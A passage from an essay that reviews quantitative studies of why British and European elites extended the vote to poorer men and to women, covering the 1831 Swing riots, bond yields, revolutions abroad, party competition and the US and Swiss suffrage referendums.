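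Aidt and Franck mapped 2,818 of these riots and counted those within 10 km of each of the 244 English constituencies. The average constituency had 9.5 riots nearby, but 35 had none. Most constituencies were small market towns, so rural riots happened close to the people who could vote. Aidt and Franck measured support for reform by the share of each constituency's seats that went to Whigs and Radicals, who backed the bill. The average share rose from 42.9 per cent in 1830 to 56.6 per cent in 1831. They estimated in three ways how much of this 13.7-point gain came from the riots.

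| Method | What it compares | Effect on the average Whig share |
|---|---|---|
| Least squares | Constituencies with more and fewer riots, allowing for past voting, patronage, jobs and population | 5 points |
| Matching | Constituencies with at least two riots and similar ones with one or none | 11 points |
| Distance from Sevenoaks | Constituencies that had more or fewer riots because of where the riots started | 24 points |

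The first estimate, 5.2 points, is based on a finding that each extra riot nearby raised the Whig share by 0.47 points. Aidt and Franck describe this total effect as about half of the Whig gain, but the gain was 13.7 points, so it is less than two fifths. The matching estimate is about four fifths of the gain. The last figure is the effect they found for one riot, 2.5 points, multiplied by the average number of riots. It is larger than the whole gain, which implies that the Whigs would have lost ground without the riots. But it is very imprecise, and the true effect could plausibly be anywhere between 4 and 44 points.

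Aidt and Franck used distance because places with riots may have differed from other places in ways that nobody recorded. Labourers tended to riot when they heard that others nearby had done so, and the riots spread along the main roads from Kent. Aidt and Franck calculated the walking time from Sevenoaks to each constituency at 30 km a day. Constituencies had about one fewer riot for each extra day's walk. They then used only the differences in rioting that this distance could explain, assuming that distance from Sevenoaks affected votes only through the riots.

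That assumption is hard to check, because places near Sevenoaks had other things in common, such as being in the south-east. When Aidt and Franck also controlled for latitude and longitude, distance from Sevenoaks no longer predicted the riots well enough to estimate their effect reliably. A statistical test designed for weak predictors still indicated that the riots had some effect.

The placebo tests are more convincing. They look for effects where and when the riots could not have had any. The number of Swing riots near a constituency does not predict how well the Whigs did there in 1826 or 1830, before most of the riots happened, or in 1835. It also does not predict how the constituency's members voted on the 1867 reform bill. Earlier riots over food and wages do not predict the 1831 result in the way they would if restless districts had simply favoured the Whigs. Riots between 50 and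 75 km away had no clear effect.

Voters may also have been rewarding the Whig government for suppressing the riots. The Whigs did better in counties where courts had given more of the rioters harsh sentences, but worse in counties where the government had set up special commissions to try them quickly. Allowing for the sentences and the commissions did not reduce the estimated effect of the riots.

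If voters were afraid, they probably feared more than the labourers, since the bill offered the labourers nothing and voters knew it. Aidt and Franck think voters feared that radicals would use the rioters to start a revolution, and hoped that a limited reform would satisfy the middle-class reformers who might otherwise join them. This is close to the strategy described in the *Poor Man's Guardian* letter, and quite different from a model in which the poor get control of taxation. The Whig leaders had wanted reform long before the riots, so the riots can explain why they won a majority but not why they proposed the bill.

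### The vote of March 1831

Grey needed the election because the old House of Commons had approved his bill in principle by only 302 votes to 301, on 23 March 1831. Aidt and Franck, in *What Motivates an Oligarchic Elite to Democratize?*, analysed the votes of the 466 English members who took part. Most followed their party, but 37 Tories voted for the bill and 8 Whigs voted against it, and in so close a vote these 45 members decided the result.

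To find out what had moved them, Aidt and Franck used a list of 2,726 protests between January 1828 and the vote. A team under the historian Charles Tilly had compiled the list from London periodicals. About a fifth of the protests were violent. For each county, Aidt and Franck added up the people who took part in each kind of protest. They also counted the petitions for and against reform from each constituency.

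Rural violence had no detectable effect on how members voted. Urban violence did have an effect when Aidt and Franck left the other kinds of protest out of the analysis. An extra 10,000 participants in a member's county made him 24 percentage points more likely to support the bill. The same number at peaceful gatherings about reform made him 2.5 points more likely to support it, and each extra petition for reform added 2.7 points.

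When Aidt and Franck tested all of these together, only the petitions and the peaceful agitation still had a detectable effect. They concluded that public opinion had influenced members more than fear of revolution. The evidence for this ranking is thin. Both effects are significant only at the 10 per cent level, although the statistical evidence for them is stronger when Aidt and Franck leave out variables that add little. The estimate for urban violence fell to 5.5 points, but its margin of error is about 25 points either way, so the true effect could still be as large as the earlier estimate.

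A peaceful protest can also be frightening. In May 1830, more than 100,000 people attended a meeting in Warwickshire. An MP who read about it might have found their arguments impressive, but he might also have wondered what so many people would do if Parliament ignored them. Aidt and Franck count such meetings as evidence of public opinion, so they may underestimate the effect of fear.

Self-interest mattered too. County members were 27 percentage points more likely than other members to support the bill, which raised the number of county seats from 80 to 144 and gave the vote to more tenants, whom landlords could influence. Members were also slightly more favourable if their region stood to gain seats overall. But members whose own constituencies the bill would abolish were not clearly more hostile than others of the same party, which is surprising if they cared mainly about keeping their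 seats.

Some members had self-interested reasons both to support the bill and to oppose it. James Willoughby Gordon, a Tory army officer who sat for Launceston, owed his seat to a patron who wanted him to oppose the bill. He replied that opposing it was "quite impossible for me as the senior officer upon the King's staff". He stayed away from the vote and resigned his seat within two weeks.

Aidt and Franck calculate that about ten more English members would have supported the bill if urban violence had been fairly high in every county rather than fairly low. They estimate almost the same effect for petitions. The vote was so close that either could have decided the outcome, but so could many smaller influences. English members rejected the bill by 237 votes to 229. Welsh and Irish members gave the bill its majority, and Aidt and Franck had no data on protest in Ireland.

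### Why the two results can both be true

Rural riots seem to have changed how people voted in the election of April to June 1831, but not how MPs had voted in March. One reason is that voters and patrons in a market town could see the damage for themselves, while most MPs did not live in the places they represented and many spent the winter in London. They had more reason to notice events like the clash there on 9 November 1830, when between 1,000 and 1,500 people confronted the police.

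The two studies also measure different things. The study of the election measures whether riots helped Whigs defeat Tories, while the study of the March vote compares members of the same party. If a riot led a town to replace its Tory with a Whig, the effect would appear only in the election. Nearly all the members who voted in March had won their seats by September 1830, before most of the rioting.

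Aidt and Franck also measured riots differently, counting those within 10 km of each town for the election but using county totals for the March vote. County totals are a cruder measure of what a member or his friends had experienced, so a real effect of rural violence would be harder to detect.

Neither study covers the last stage, when the House of Lords and the king had to consent. The Lords rejected the bill in the autumn of 1831. Grey offered to resign the following May, and unrest spread through the towns of the Midlands and the North, with some support from middle-class reform associations. William IV then gave up trying to form a Tory government and promised to create enough new lords to pass the bill. The Tory lords gave way to keep their majority. Fear may have mattered more here than at any earlier point, since neither the king nor the lords had to face voters. But researchers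 cannot test this by comparing places with more and less unrest, because the decision was made by one king.

### What investors thought

Investors have less reason than politicians to exaggerate or hide their fears, because they lose money if they misjudge a danger. Dasgupta and Ziblatt (2015), in *How Did Britain Democratize?*, therefore looked at the price of the consol, a British government bond that paid 3 per cent a year and had no end date. If investors worry that the government may fall or stop paying, they offer less for the bond, and its yield rises. A bond that pays £3 a year yields 3.3 per cent at £90 and 4 per cent at £75.

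The study covers the two years before and after each Reform Act, and the same period around 1842 and 1848. In both of those years the Chartists, a mass movement, demanded votes for all men, but Parliament refused and the authorities suppressed the protests.

| Year | What happened | Rise in yield, from lowest to highest |
|---|---|---|
| 1832 | Reform | 20% |
| 1842 | Repression | 16% |
| 1848 | Repression | 20% |
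| 1867 | Reform | 10% |
| 1884 | Reform | 6% |

In 1832, the swing was larger than in 88 per cent of the periods of the same length that Dasgupta and Ziblatt drew at random between 1825 and 1890. In 1867 it was larger than in 57 per cent, and in 1884 it was larger than in only 25 per cent. Belgium's 1893 reform produced about the same swing as Britain's 1832 reform, while the swing in the Netherlands in 1848 was almost four times as large.

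Investors were evidently worried in 1831 and 1832, but it is less clear that they feared a revolution. Dasgupta and Ziblatt trace the increases in bond yields partly to unrest, including the Swing riots, and partly to deadlock in Parliament, such as the defeat of reform bills. Deadlock can worry investors even without unrest. Bond prices also respond to wars and banking crises, and Britain had a serious banking crisis in 1866.

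The Chartist years suggest that Britain's rulers could respond to unrest without extending the vote. In 1848, the government put soldiers and cannon in London and enrolled 85,000 special constables. Yields then fell, just as they did after the Acts of 1832 and 1867. Investors were apparently as worried in 1848 as in 1832, and repression reassured them about as well as reform did. Fear can therefore explain why the government acted, but not why it chose reform in one year and repression in another. Boix's point about the difficulty of repression may partly explain the choice. In 1832 many middle-class people supported reform, whereas in 1848 many were available as constables.

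The small movement in 1884 suggests that fear had little to do with that Act, so one of the other accounts must explain more of it.

### Revolutions in other countries

Local unrest is hard to use as a measure of danger, because the same causes may produce both unrest and reform. A bad harvest might bring people onto the streets and also weaken a government that had resisted reform. Aidt and Jensen (2014), in *Workers of the World, Unite!*, avoided this problem by looking at revolutions abroad. Danish politics did not cause the 1848 revolution in Paris, but that revolution could change what the Danish king expected in Copenhagen.

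Aidt and Jensen listed 42 revolutionary events in Europe between 1820 and 1938. An event qualified if, for at least a month, two or more armed groups with substantial popular support each controlled important parts of the state. The main analysis uses the 16 largest events and covers 12 countries in Western Europe. For each country and year, they counted the events in other countries, and some versions gave more weight to events in countries that were nearby or had a related language. They left out women's suffrage and tracked only the removal of barriers such as property qualifications.

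Aidt and Jensen found that one more revolutionary event abroad increased the share of men with the vote by almost 2 percentage points. It also raised the odds of a major reform in the same year by 75 per cent, so a 4 per cent chance of reform would rise to nearly 7 per cent. They give a long-run effect of about 30 percentage points, but their equation implies this only if an extra event occurs every year, because the effect of a single event fades.

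In Denmark, for example, news of risings arrived in March 1848 from one city after another, each nearer than the last. The political scientist Kurt Weyland, whom Aidt and Jensen quote, writes that the king "could almost predict the hour when it would reach Copenhagen". On 18 March, with a crowd outside his palace, Frederick VII promised a constitution with a wider franchise, and he signed it the following year. Denmark had no revolution, so the danger would not show up in a count of Danish revolutions.

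News of a revolution also spreads ideas, so the French example might have inspired Danish liberals rather than alarmed them. Aidt and Jensen tested this in several ways. They allowed for anything that affected all the countries at the same time, such as an influential book. They also took about 370 liberal and radical writers, including Mill and Victor Hugo, and counted how many from each country were alive each year, whether at home or in exile. The number of writers had no clear effect on reform, and allowing for it did not weaken the effect of revolutions. But a count of famous authors is a poor guide to what members of a parliament believed. For example, the Commons rejected Mill's amendment in 1867, when he was one of its members.

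Revolutions had more effect on nearby countries. Fear of unrest could explain this, since unrest is more likely to spread to a neighbour, but ideas also travel more easily between neighbours. Revolutions abroad also had less effect where incomes were more unequal, which is harder to explain by the spread of ideas. This supports Boix, who expects elites in very unequal countries to use force rather than extend the vote, against Acemoglu and Robinson, but only a few countries have usable data.

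The study has fewer independent cases than its 118 years suggest, because most of the reforms that followed revolutions came in a few waves, mainly around 1848 and at the end of the First World War. Aidt and Jensen get similar results when they stop in 1913, so the war alone cannot explain their findings. But their conclusion still depends heavily on how one interprets the events of 1830 and 1848.

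### Poor men and women in Przeworski's data

Przeworski's *Conquered or Granted?* covers countries all over the world from the beginning of representative government. For the years after the First World War, he could compare changes in the franchise with records of riots, strikes and demonstrations, and he found that reform was much more likely after unrest.

Most of Western Europe had already given poor men the vote by then, so this result mainly concerns other countries and later reforms. It is also a simple correlation. Aidt and Jensen (2011) point out in the working-paper version of *Workers of the World, Unite!* that local strikes and riots may have the same causes as reform. A government that is losing control may face more strikes and also offer more concessions, even if the strikes frighten nobody.

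Przeworski's contrast between class and sex partly answers this. He concludes that poor men had to fight for the vote, while women gained it through party competition. If turbulent times weakened governments and so produced every kind of reform, they should have brought votes to women as reliably as to poor men.

The contrast is imperfect because some countries gave women and poorer men the vote in the same reform. In those cases, a threat from working men may have helped women get the vote even though women posed no threat themselves. Przeworski's data can establish a pattern across many countries, but explaining any one reform requires closer study.

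### What would separate fear from persuasion

All of these studies measure fear indirectly. They use riots and foreign revolutions, which ought to have frightened people, or bond prices, which moved when people were frightened. But people could also learn from a riot that the rioters were desperate. Someone who had never thought about farm wages might see a burning haystack and conclude that the labourers' complaints were justified. If he then voted for a Whig, the figures would look the same as if he had been afraid.

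The sample of threats is also biased, because historians write more about the unrest before a successful reform than about movements that frightened a government for a few weeks and came to nothing. If the failures drop out of the record, threats look more effective than they were. Tilly's list of protests and the bond study's inclusion of the Chartists both reduce this bias. The record can also understate the effect of threats, because a threat may work so quickly that no riot takes place.

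Some of the existing results still favour fear over sympathy. The Swing rioters were protesting mainly about wages and machines, so sympathy with their complaints gave voters little reason to support giving Manchester seats in Parliament. Riots more than 50 km away had no clear effect on the vote, although newspapers reported them. Distant readers could learn about the labourers' hardship, but only people near the riots had to worry about their own barns. The Whig government was also transporting rioters to Australia, which gave voters who sympathised with them little reason to support it.

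By 1835, places that had been close to the riots were no more likely to vote Whig than other places, which also suggests that the riots had worked through fear rather than persuasion. Fear should fade once the danger passes, while people who have changed their minds about who deserves a say should mostly stay changed. This evidence is weaker than it looks, however, because the Reform Act had already passed, so a voter who still believed in reform no longer needed to vote Whig to get it.

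A better test would compare what the same people did before, during and after a period of unrest. On 23 February 1830, six months before the first Swing riot, the Commons rejected a proposal to give seats to Birmingham, Leeds and Manchester. Many of the members who voted that day voted again on Grey's bill in March 1831. If fear changed their minds, those who switched sides should come mainly from places with violence, and should have lost interest in further reform when calm returned. If petitions and arguments changed their minds, those who switched should come mainly from places that petitioned, including quiet ones, and should have kept supporting reform in the calm years after 1832, when it would not make them safer.

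## Why men gave women the vote

Since women posed little threat of revolution, the main remaining explanations for their enfranchisement are that parties stood to gain, that men had little to lose, and that men believed women should have the vote. Women were about half of all adults, in every class and region, so admitting them was a large concession. But they had some leverage, because they could collect signatures, raise money and canvass for candidates, and once enfranchised they could vote for the politicians who had supported them.

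### Four routes to the vote

Male voters did not always make the decision to give women the vote. In *Women & the Vote*, Teele (2020) sorts countries by how women first got equal voting rights.

| Route | What happened | Share of countries |
|---|---|---|
| Gradual | Some men could already vote, and women joined them later | 44% |
| Imposed | A colonial power or an occupier decided | 28% |
| Universal | Men and women got the vote together, the first time anyone did | 15% |
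| Hybrid | Some men voted early, and a new constitution after a change of regime included women | 14% |

Only the gradual route raises the question of why existing voters shared their power. Teele counts 177 countries, which leaves fewer than 80, and in some of those voters played no part either. In Brazil, for example, a dictatorship introduced the reform.

Teele argues that in these gradual cases, women got the vote when elections were competitive and the suffrage movement was strong. Suppose a party has 48 per cent of the male vote and its only rival has 52. If as many women as men voted, and 54 per cent of the women chose the weaker party, it would win with 51 per cent. A party that already had 55 per cent of the male vote would win without these women, so it would gain nothing from their votes.

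The weaker party cannot be sure of that 54 per cent, because women have never voted. Teele thinks the movement helped by informing politicians about what women wanted and by offering them an organisation that could bring women to the polls. Morgan-Collins (2018), in *The Electoral Impact of Newly Enfranchised Groups*, argues that organisation mattered in the United States, where women's votes could change elections in women's favour only if a strong movement had defined what they had in common.

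### Britain, France and the American states

British politicians were slow to act on their stated support for women's suffrage. According to the historian Robert Tombs, most Conservative and Liberal MPs had come to support some form of it during the 1890s, and in 1904 the Commons passed a motion in favour by 184 votes to 70. Women waited another 14 years for the vote. A limited bill put off Liberal leaders because it would have given the vote mostly to women with property, whom politicians expected to vote Conservative. Some trade unionists and socialists disliked giving middle-class women the vote while many working men had none.

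In *Militancy shines on the big screen*, an article for Democratic Audit, Teele credits an alliance with changing these calculations. By 1912 the National Union of Women's Suffrage Societies, led by Millicent Garrett Fawcett, had lost patience with the Liberals. It began raising money and providing organisers for the young Labour Party's candidates. Although the women could not vote, their support for Labour could now make the Liberals lose seats.

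The alliance was never tested in a general election, because the war cancelled the one due by 1915. But the 1918 Act fit the parties' interests. It removed nearly all the remaining restrictions on men, which met Labour's objection. It gave the vote to women only if they were over 30 and they or their husbands had property, and Teele notes that conservative parties often insisted on limits like these.

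In France, the lower house voted for women's suffrage in 1919 by 344 to 97, but the Senate rejected it in 1922 by 156 to 134. The Radicals, who were strong in the Senate, wanted to keep the Catholic Church out of politics and feared that women would vote as their priests advised. Some deputies may have voted for suffrage because they expected the Senate to reject it. The conflict over the Church and the republic also divided French women, and Teele attributes the delay partly to the suffragists' cautious tactics. The Senate never agreed to women's suffrage, and Charles de Gaulle's provisional government introduced it by decree in 1944, when France had no elected parliament.

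*Remember the Ladies*, a chapter of Teele's book *Forging the Franchise* (2018), argues that reform in US states required both competitive legislatures and a broad coalition of women. Teele traces this coalition through the growing membership of a large non-partisan suffrage organisation.

Teele also found that, in 32 countries, the heads of state when women got the vote were almost evenly divided between left, centre and right. This counts against the idea that conservatism kept women from voting. It fits her electoral argument, since any party might expect to gain in the right circumstances. But the same split would appear if people in every party had gradually come to think that women should vote, so it doesn't show whether parties acted for electoral gain or out of conviction.

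### When belief and advantage point in opposite directions

In Latin America, the parties that stood to gain from women's suffrage were for decades not the ones that believed in it, so the region provides a better way to separate the two motives. *Explaining Female Suffrage Reform in Latin America* (Castillo, 2019) studied Chile, Ecuador, Peru and Uruguay in detail and compared them with the rest of the region. Neither the strength of the women's movement nor the degree of electoral competition explains why some Latin American countries gave women the vote 32 years before others.

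Before the Second World War, most politicians in the region expected women to follow the Church and vote conservative. Conservative parties therefore had a reason to enfranchise them, but most did not because they thought politics would draw women away from the family. Their anticlerical opponents usually believed that women should vote, but they also held back because they expected to lose elections if women did.

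Castillo concludes that reform requires both motives, or at least that neither can weigh against it. Uruguay and Ecuador gave women the vote early because the electoral consequences were unclear or seemed unimportant, so politicians could follow their beliefs. Ecuador did so in 1929 without a suffrage movement. After the war, most parties accepted that women should vote, and the timing depended on who needed their votes. In Chile, a political realignment around anti-communism changed the governing Radical Party's electoral calculations, and women got the national vote in 1949. They had voted in municipal elections since 1935, with separate tallies for men and women, so the parties could already see how women voted.

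Conservatives sometimes led suffrage reform. In Peru, General Manuel Odría's authoritarian government gave women the vote in 1955, which Castillo attributes to Odría's need to build an electoral coalition.

The weak point is that it is hard to know what the parties believed. If a party's opposition to women's votes it expected to gain from is the only evidence that it held a hostile belief, no such opposition can count against the theory. Speeches provide separate evidence, but politicians may have said that women belonged at home because they were unsure how women would vote. Even so, party advantage alone doesn't easily explain why Catholic conservatives in several countries spent decades passing up voters they thought were friendly.

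### Where women were scarce

American men first gave women the vote where the suffrage movement was weakest. Wyoming Territory did so in 1869 and Utah Territory in 1870, with hardly any campaign in either. By the end of 1914, twelve states, including Wyoming and Utah, had given women the vote. Ten of them were in the West, while the national suffrage organisations had their headquarters in the East.

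Braun and Kvasnicka (2011), in *Men, Women, and the Ballot*, trace this pattern to the scarcity of women in the West. Most settlers were men, so among people aged 15 to 49 in 1870, the West had 330 men for every 100 women, compared with only 95 in the Northeast. Men in the West could therefore give women the vote and still outvote them easily.

To see the difference, suppose 40 per cent of men and 60 per cent of women want to ban alcohol, and everyone in this age group votes.

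| Region | Men per 100 women | Women's share of voters | Support for the ban |
|---|---|---|---|
| West, 1870 | 330 | 23% | 44.7% |
| West, 1910 | 150 | 40% | 48.0% |
| Midwest, 1870 | 126 | 44% | 48.8% |
| Northeast, 1870 | 95 | 51% | 50.3% |

Men's views are the same in every row, and so are women's, but the women's votes pass the ban only in the Northeast. A Western man who wanted to keep drinking could therefore vote for women's suffrage without bringing about a ban. In the condition from the discussion of sympathy (w × b > c), c is close to zero while the newcomers are too few to change any result, and rises sharply once there are enough of them to change one.

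To test this, Braun and Kvasnicka followed the 48 mainland states and territories from 1869 to 1919. For each decade, they checked whether those that had not yet enfranchised women were more likely to do so if they started the decade with more men per woman. They controlled for factors including wealth, manufacturing, the size of towns, and the shares of immigrants, non-white people and Mormons.

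Each extra man per 100 women raised the rate of adoption by a little over 3 per cent. These increases compound, so a state with the West's 1910 ratio would have adopted women's suffrage at nearly five times the rate of a state with the Northeast's (104 men per 100 women), other things being equal. The size of the effect depends heavily on the method. In a simpler version of the analysis, ten extra men per 100 women raised the chance of reform in a given decade by 1.4 percentage points, or by 2.2 when each state was compared only with itself over time. The 1910 gap between West and Northeast would then raise the chance by 6 to 10 points, which is still large compared with the average chance of about 13 per cent per decade.

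The main rival explanations fit the evidence poorly. If frontier life had made men more egalitarian, the West should have been ahead on other rights too, but many Northeastern states gave wives property rights earlier. Territories could enfranchise women without a referendum, but being a territory made no detectable difference. New Mexico, one of the two Western states with a fairly even balance of men and women, was the last in the region to let women vote.

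Utah was the other, and among the first to give women the vote. Its Mormon leaders wanted to show Congress that polygamy did not degrade women. Historians also think the leaders wanted Mormon women's votes to protect the Mormon majority against newcomers, who were mostly unmarried non-Mormon men. If they are right, Utah fits the party account closely, with a church in place of a party.

Braun and Kvasnicka say they can't tell why a scarcity of women helped. Some Western legislators hoped the vote would attract women from the East. Women may also have had more influence over men in places where wives were hard to find. Only the second explanation could account for much after the early years. There are also only 29 reforms to study, 24 of them after 1909.

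The bunching of these reforms bears on whether men acted from conviction. Reform sped up, with 17 states acting between 1917 and 1919, even though the West was becoming less male throughout the period. If the ratio of men to women were all that counted, western men should have become more reluctant and reform should have slowed down. The ratio helps explain which states went first, but something else must have raised support across the country.

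### The price of a large group

The British Parliament kept women from becoming a majority of voters by setting an age limit of 30 and a property rule. If women had voted from the age of 21, like men, they would have outnumbered male voters, partly because so many men had died in the war. The limits cut them to about 8.5 million, or two fifths of the electorate, the same share as in the American West in 1910. Ten years later, after women had voted in several elections without forming a bloc against men, Parliament removed the limits.

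In a 2010 version of their study, Braun and Kvasnicka suggest that the large size of the American South's Black population may also help explain why the region took so long to give Black people full political rights. They conclude that smaller groups should find it easier to gain rights from people who are free to refuse.

This applies only when the group depends on goodwill. If a group can revolt, a larger one is more dangerous to existing voters, so the threat account makes its inclusion more likely. A larger group also offers more votes to whichever party expects to win its support. The party with 48 per cent of the men won because there were as many women as men. If there had been only a quarter as many women, winning the same 54 per cent of them would have left the party with 49.2 per cent of the total vote, and it would have lost. When a group is small, existing voters lose little by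 including it and parties gain little, so the decision can depend more on what people believe.

### Did militancy work?

The suffragettes, the radical wing of the British movement, began by heckling politicians. They went on to smash windows, pour acid into post boxes, set fires and plant explosives (encyclopedia 1914-1918-online), which gave them real leverage.

Militancy probably helped at first. Before 1906, MPs could support women's suffrage in principle and expect nothing to come of it. By 1910 a cross-party committee was drafting bills, and in May 1911 the Commons approved one by 255 votes to 88. In March 1912, a few weeks after suffragettes had smashed windows across central London, a similar bill failed by 222 to 208. Some members said the violence had changed their minds, but the swing was much too large for that alone to explain. Irish Nationalists also turned against the bill,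 because they feared a split over it would bring down the government that was about to give Ireland its own parliament.

The suffragettes stopped their campaign, which included arson, when war broke out in August 1914, so no attacks were under way when the Commons approved votes for women by 385 to 55 in June 1917. Ministers may have worried that the attacks would resume after the war. That could have added to the pressure for a settlement, but it can't explain why Wyoming, Uruguay or New Zealand gave women the vote without any such attacks. Braun and Kvasnicka say that women nowhere won the vote by force or the threat of it. Militancy is best seen as one way to get a question onto the agenda. It also lost the movement goodwill, though nobody has measured well how much.

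### Did women earn the vote through war work?

President Woodrow Wilson told the Senate in 1918, "We have made partners of the women in this war", and asked it to give them the vote. He spoke five weeks before congressional elections, so he may have had electoral reasons too.

Britain's extension of the vote to women in 1918 is a poor example of a reward for war work, because many of the women in the munitions factories were under 30 and remained excluded. French women also worked through the war, but the French Senate refused to give them the vote.

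The best evidence in favour comes from the United States. Arnsbarger (2023), in *The Political Economy of Women's Suffrage and World War I*, compared House votes on women's suffrage by congressional district in January 1915, when the House rejected it, and in May 1919, when it passed the Nineteenth Amendment. In districts where the share of women with paid work rose by 3.65 percentage points more than elsewhere between the 1910 and 1920 censuses, support for suffrage grew by about 14 points more. A second method, which predicts the change in women's employment from the industries that employed local women before the war, gives about 30 points but is much less precise.

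On average, the share of women in work fell between the two censuses, from 15.9 to 13.4 per cent, because employers dismissed many women after the war and the censuses counted unpaid family workers differently. Most of the districts that appear to have gained women workers had lost fewer than other districts. When the South is excluded, the estimate is larger but so uncertain that the true effect could be zero.

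Other things changed between the two votes. Fifteen states gave women full or presidential voting rights between 1917 and 1919, which meant that many representatives now answered to women voters. Arnsbarger's main estimates do not account for this. The House had also passed the amendment in January 1918, with no votes to spare, and the study leaves that vote out.

Arnsbarger thinks that war work changed men's opinion of what women could do. Her evidence is that men's votes in the New York and Michigan suffrage referendums moved in the same direction. But women in factories also met trade unionists and suffrage organisers, so they could have persuaded men by campaigning rather than by working. Two studies of the American Civil War make the campaigning explanation more plausible. Arnsbarger, Ferrara and Montrose, in *The U.S. Civil War's Impact on Women's Work and Political Participation*,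 find that there were more protests against alcohol in 1873–74 in towns where more women had gone out to work and more veterans were disabled. Casey Petroff argues that volunteering in that war taught women how to organise. On this view, war helps women by strengthening their movement, and this doesn't depend on men feeling grateful.

### How much is left for conviction

Conviction alone was not enough in Britain, where most MPs had favoured some form of women's suffrage for two decades before they passed it. In France, fear of the Catholic vote outweighed a belief in equality. But party advantage alone was not enough to make Latin America's conservatives extend the vote. Uruguay and Ecuador best support the persuasion account, because the parties there had little at stake and so belief seems to have decided the matter. Men in the American West also had little at stake, but the evidence for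 conviction is weaker there because some of them wanted to attract settlers or wives.

The spread of women's suffrage after 1945 is harder to explain without a change in values. Teele reports that every new constitution since 1950 that let men vote has let women vote on the same terms, and party calculations can't have favoured women in all these countries. Many new states were copying others or hoping for their approval. This is closer to Appiah's account of honour than to Mill's arguments, but it still depends on people having come to see the exclusion of women as shameful. Threat theorists concede that values mattered for British women. Przeworski finds that party competition brought women the vote worldwide, but this doesn't explain why the competition took so long to start.

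Conviction among voters can itself create party gain, though, so it would be a mistake to subtract party gain and count only the remainder as conviction. Suppose that 100 men care enough about women's suffrage to change party over it, and that they are split evenly between two parties. If 30 of them are in favour, a party that adopts the cause attracts 15 supporters from its rival and loses 35 opponents of its own, leaving it 20 votes worse off before any woman has voted. If campaigners raise the number in favour to 60, the party attracts 30 and loses 20, leaving it 10 votes better off. The party leaders' own views may not have changed. A historian who read their letters would find only electoral calculations, even though campaigners had changed the result by persuading voters.

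A successful campaign also leads politicians to expect that women will get the vote soon, so they have to consider how women will treat the party that held out longest. Teele finds this motive among Canada's federal conservatives in 1917–18, who wanted credit for a reform they saw coming. McConnaughy complains in *The Woman Suffrage Movement in America* that scholars have usually studied either politicians or movements. Studying them separately obscures how they interact, because a movement that wins over enough existing voters can get reform from politicians it has not persuaded.

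## What voters do when asked directly to admit others

A referendum is the closest thing to a direct test of voters' willingness to share the vote, because voters make the decision instead of party leaders who hope for new supporters or ministers who fear a riot. Voters usually refused at first.

### Fifty-four votes in the American states

Ballotpedia's *State women's suffrage ballot measures* lists 54 proposals for women's suffrage that went to voters in 30 states between 1867 and August 1920. Fifteen passed. Two of these, in Wyoming and Utah, were clauses in new state constitutions, so voters could reject them only by rejecting the whole constitution. Women in Wyoming had been voting for twenty years by then. Thirteen of the other 52 proposals passed, and the average yes vote across those 52 was 43 per cent.

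Voters in only six states agreed to women's suffrage at the first attempt, all of them in the West, where women were scarce. Voters in nine more states agreed after refusing at least once, and those in fifteen never agreed.

| State | Yes vote at each attempt |
|---|---|
| Kansas | 31% (1867), 42% (1894), 52% (1912) |
| Michigan | 23% (1874), 49.9% (1912), 39% (1913), 54% (1918) |
| New York | 43% (1915), 54% (1917) |
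| Oregon | 28% (1884), 48% (1900), 44% (1906), 39% (1908), 37% (1910, women taxpayers only), 52% (1912) |
| South Dakota | 33% (1890), 46% (1898), 38% (1910), 43% (1914), 48% (1916), 63% (1918) |

Support rose unevenly. In 1912, Michigan's men came within 760 votes of approving women's suffrage, out of almost half a million cast, but the following year they rejected it by a wide margin.

Iowa's men rejected women's suffrage on 5 June 1916, by about 173,000 votes to 163,000. Ryan, in *Male Opponents and Supporters of Woman Suffrage*, compared the results in the state's 99 counties with their religion, ancestry and other votes. Support for suffrage was most closely linked to support for prohibition a year later. The correlation was 0.72, so either vote accounts for about half of the variation in the other. Opposition was strongest in counties with many Germans or Catholics. In Roselle, a German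 Catholic township, 3.7 per cent voted yes, compared with 86.4 per cent in nearby Glidden, which had few Germans or Catholics.

Ryan thinks both sides expected women to vote for prohibition and voted accordingly. The same religious outlook could also have led men to favour both prohibition and women's suffrage without any calculation. But two earlier votes in Minnesota suggest that men did consider what women would do with the vote. In 1875, 56 per cent agreed to let women vote on school affairs. Two years later, 55 per cent refused to let them vote on whether to allow local alcohol sales. Some of these men may simply have thought schools a more suitable subject for women than alcohol sales, though.

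In *Woman Suffrage in the Progressive Era*, McDonagh and Price (1985) studied woman suffrage referendums in six states between 1910 and 1918 and also found that prohibition mattered more than party. Germans, whether Catholic or Protestant, and city voters were the most consistent opponents, though in Iowa the size of a community made almost no difference. Other Catholics showed no consistent pattern.

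McDonagh and Price found that, except in the West, ordinary voters were more hostile to women's suffrage than legislators were. One likely reason is that legislators vote in public. Once women could vote, they could reward a legislator who had supported them, but they could not identify the men who had voted yes in a secret ballot. The prospect of its future votes therefore gives an excluded group leverage over politicians but hardly any over voters. Voters also give up more than legislators do, because doubling the electorate halves each voter's influence, while a legislator still has one seat.

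The difference fits poorly with Lizzeri and Persico's public-goods account, in which a majority might pass a reform by referendum that parties were reluctant to offer. But their model was about extending the vote to poorer people, and the men of Iowa were not choosing between public goods, such as sewers, and favours to particular voters.

Some legislatures avoided asking the voters. The US Constitution lets each state legislature decide how to choose presidential electors, so several gave women a vote for president by ordinary law. But Ohio's law went to a referendum in 1917, and 57 per cent of voters rejected it.

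The Nineteenth Amendment needed the approval of Congress and three quarters of the state legislatures, but not a popular vote. Texas men refused women the vote in May 1919, and the Texas legislature ratified the amendment the next month. In 33 of the 48 states, male voters had either refused full women's suffrage every time they were asked or never been asked.

### Switzerland in 1959 and 1971

Switzerland could not give women the federal vote without asking its male voters, because changing the federal constitution required a majority of voters and a majority of cantons. In 1959, 67 per cent of voters rejected women's suffrage, and only Geneva, Neuchâtel and Vaud had majorities in favour, according to Le News (2021). On 7 February 1971, 65.7 per cent approved it.

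These were the only two national votes, but Slotwinski and Stutzer (2022) count about sixty more in the cantons between 1919 and 1971. Support was low in the early ones. *Universal Suffrage and Direct Democracy* (Studer, 2003) reports that support in the city of Basel rose only from 29 per cent in 1927 to 37 per cent in 1946. National support later doubled in the twelve years between the two national votes.

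Studer attributes the reversal to several combined changes. More women went out to work, families became smaller, and by 1971 about one Swiss woman in six was using the contraceptive pill. Politicians who regretted these changes no longer thought voting would make women less feminine. They pointed to other countries and to Vaud, Geneva and Neuchâtel, where women had been voting on cantonal matters for about a decade.

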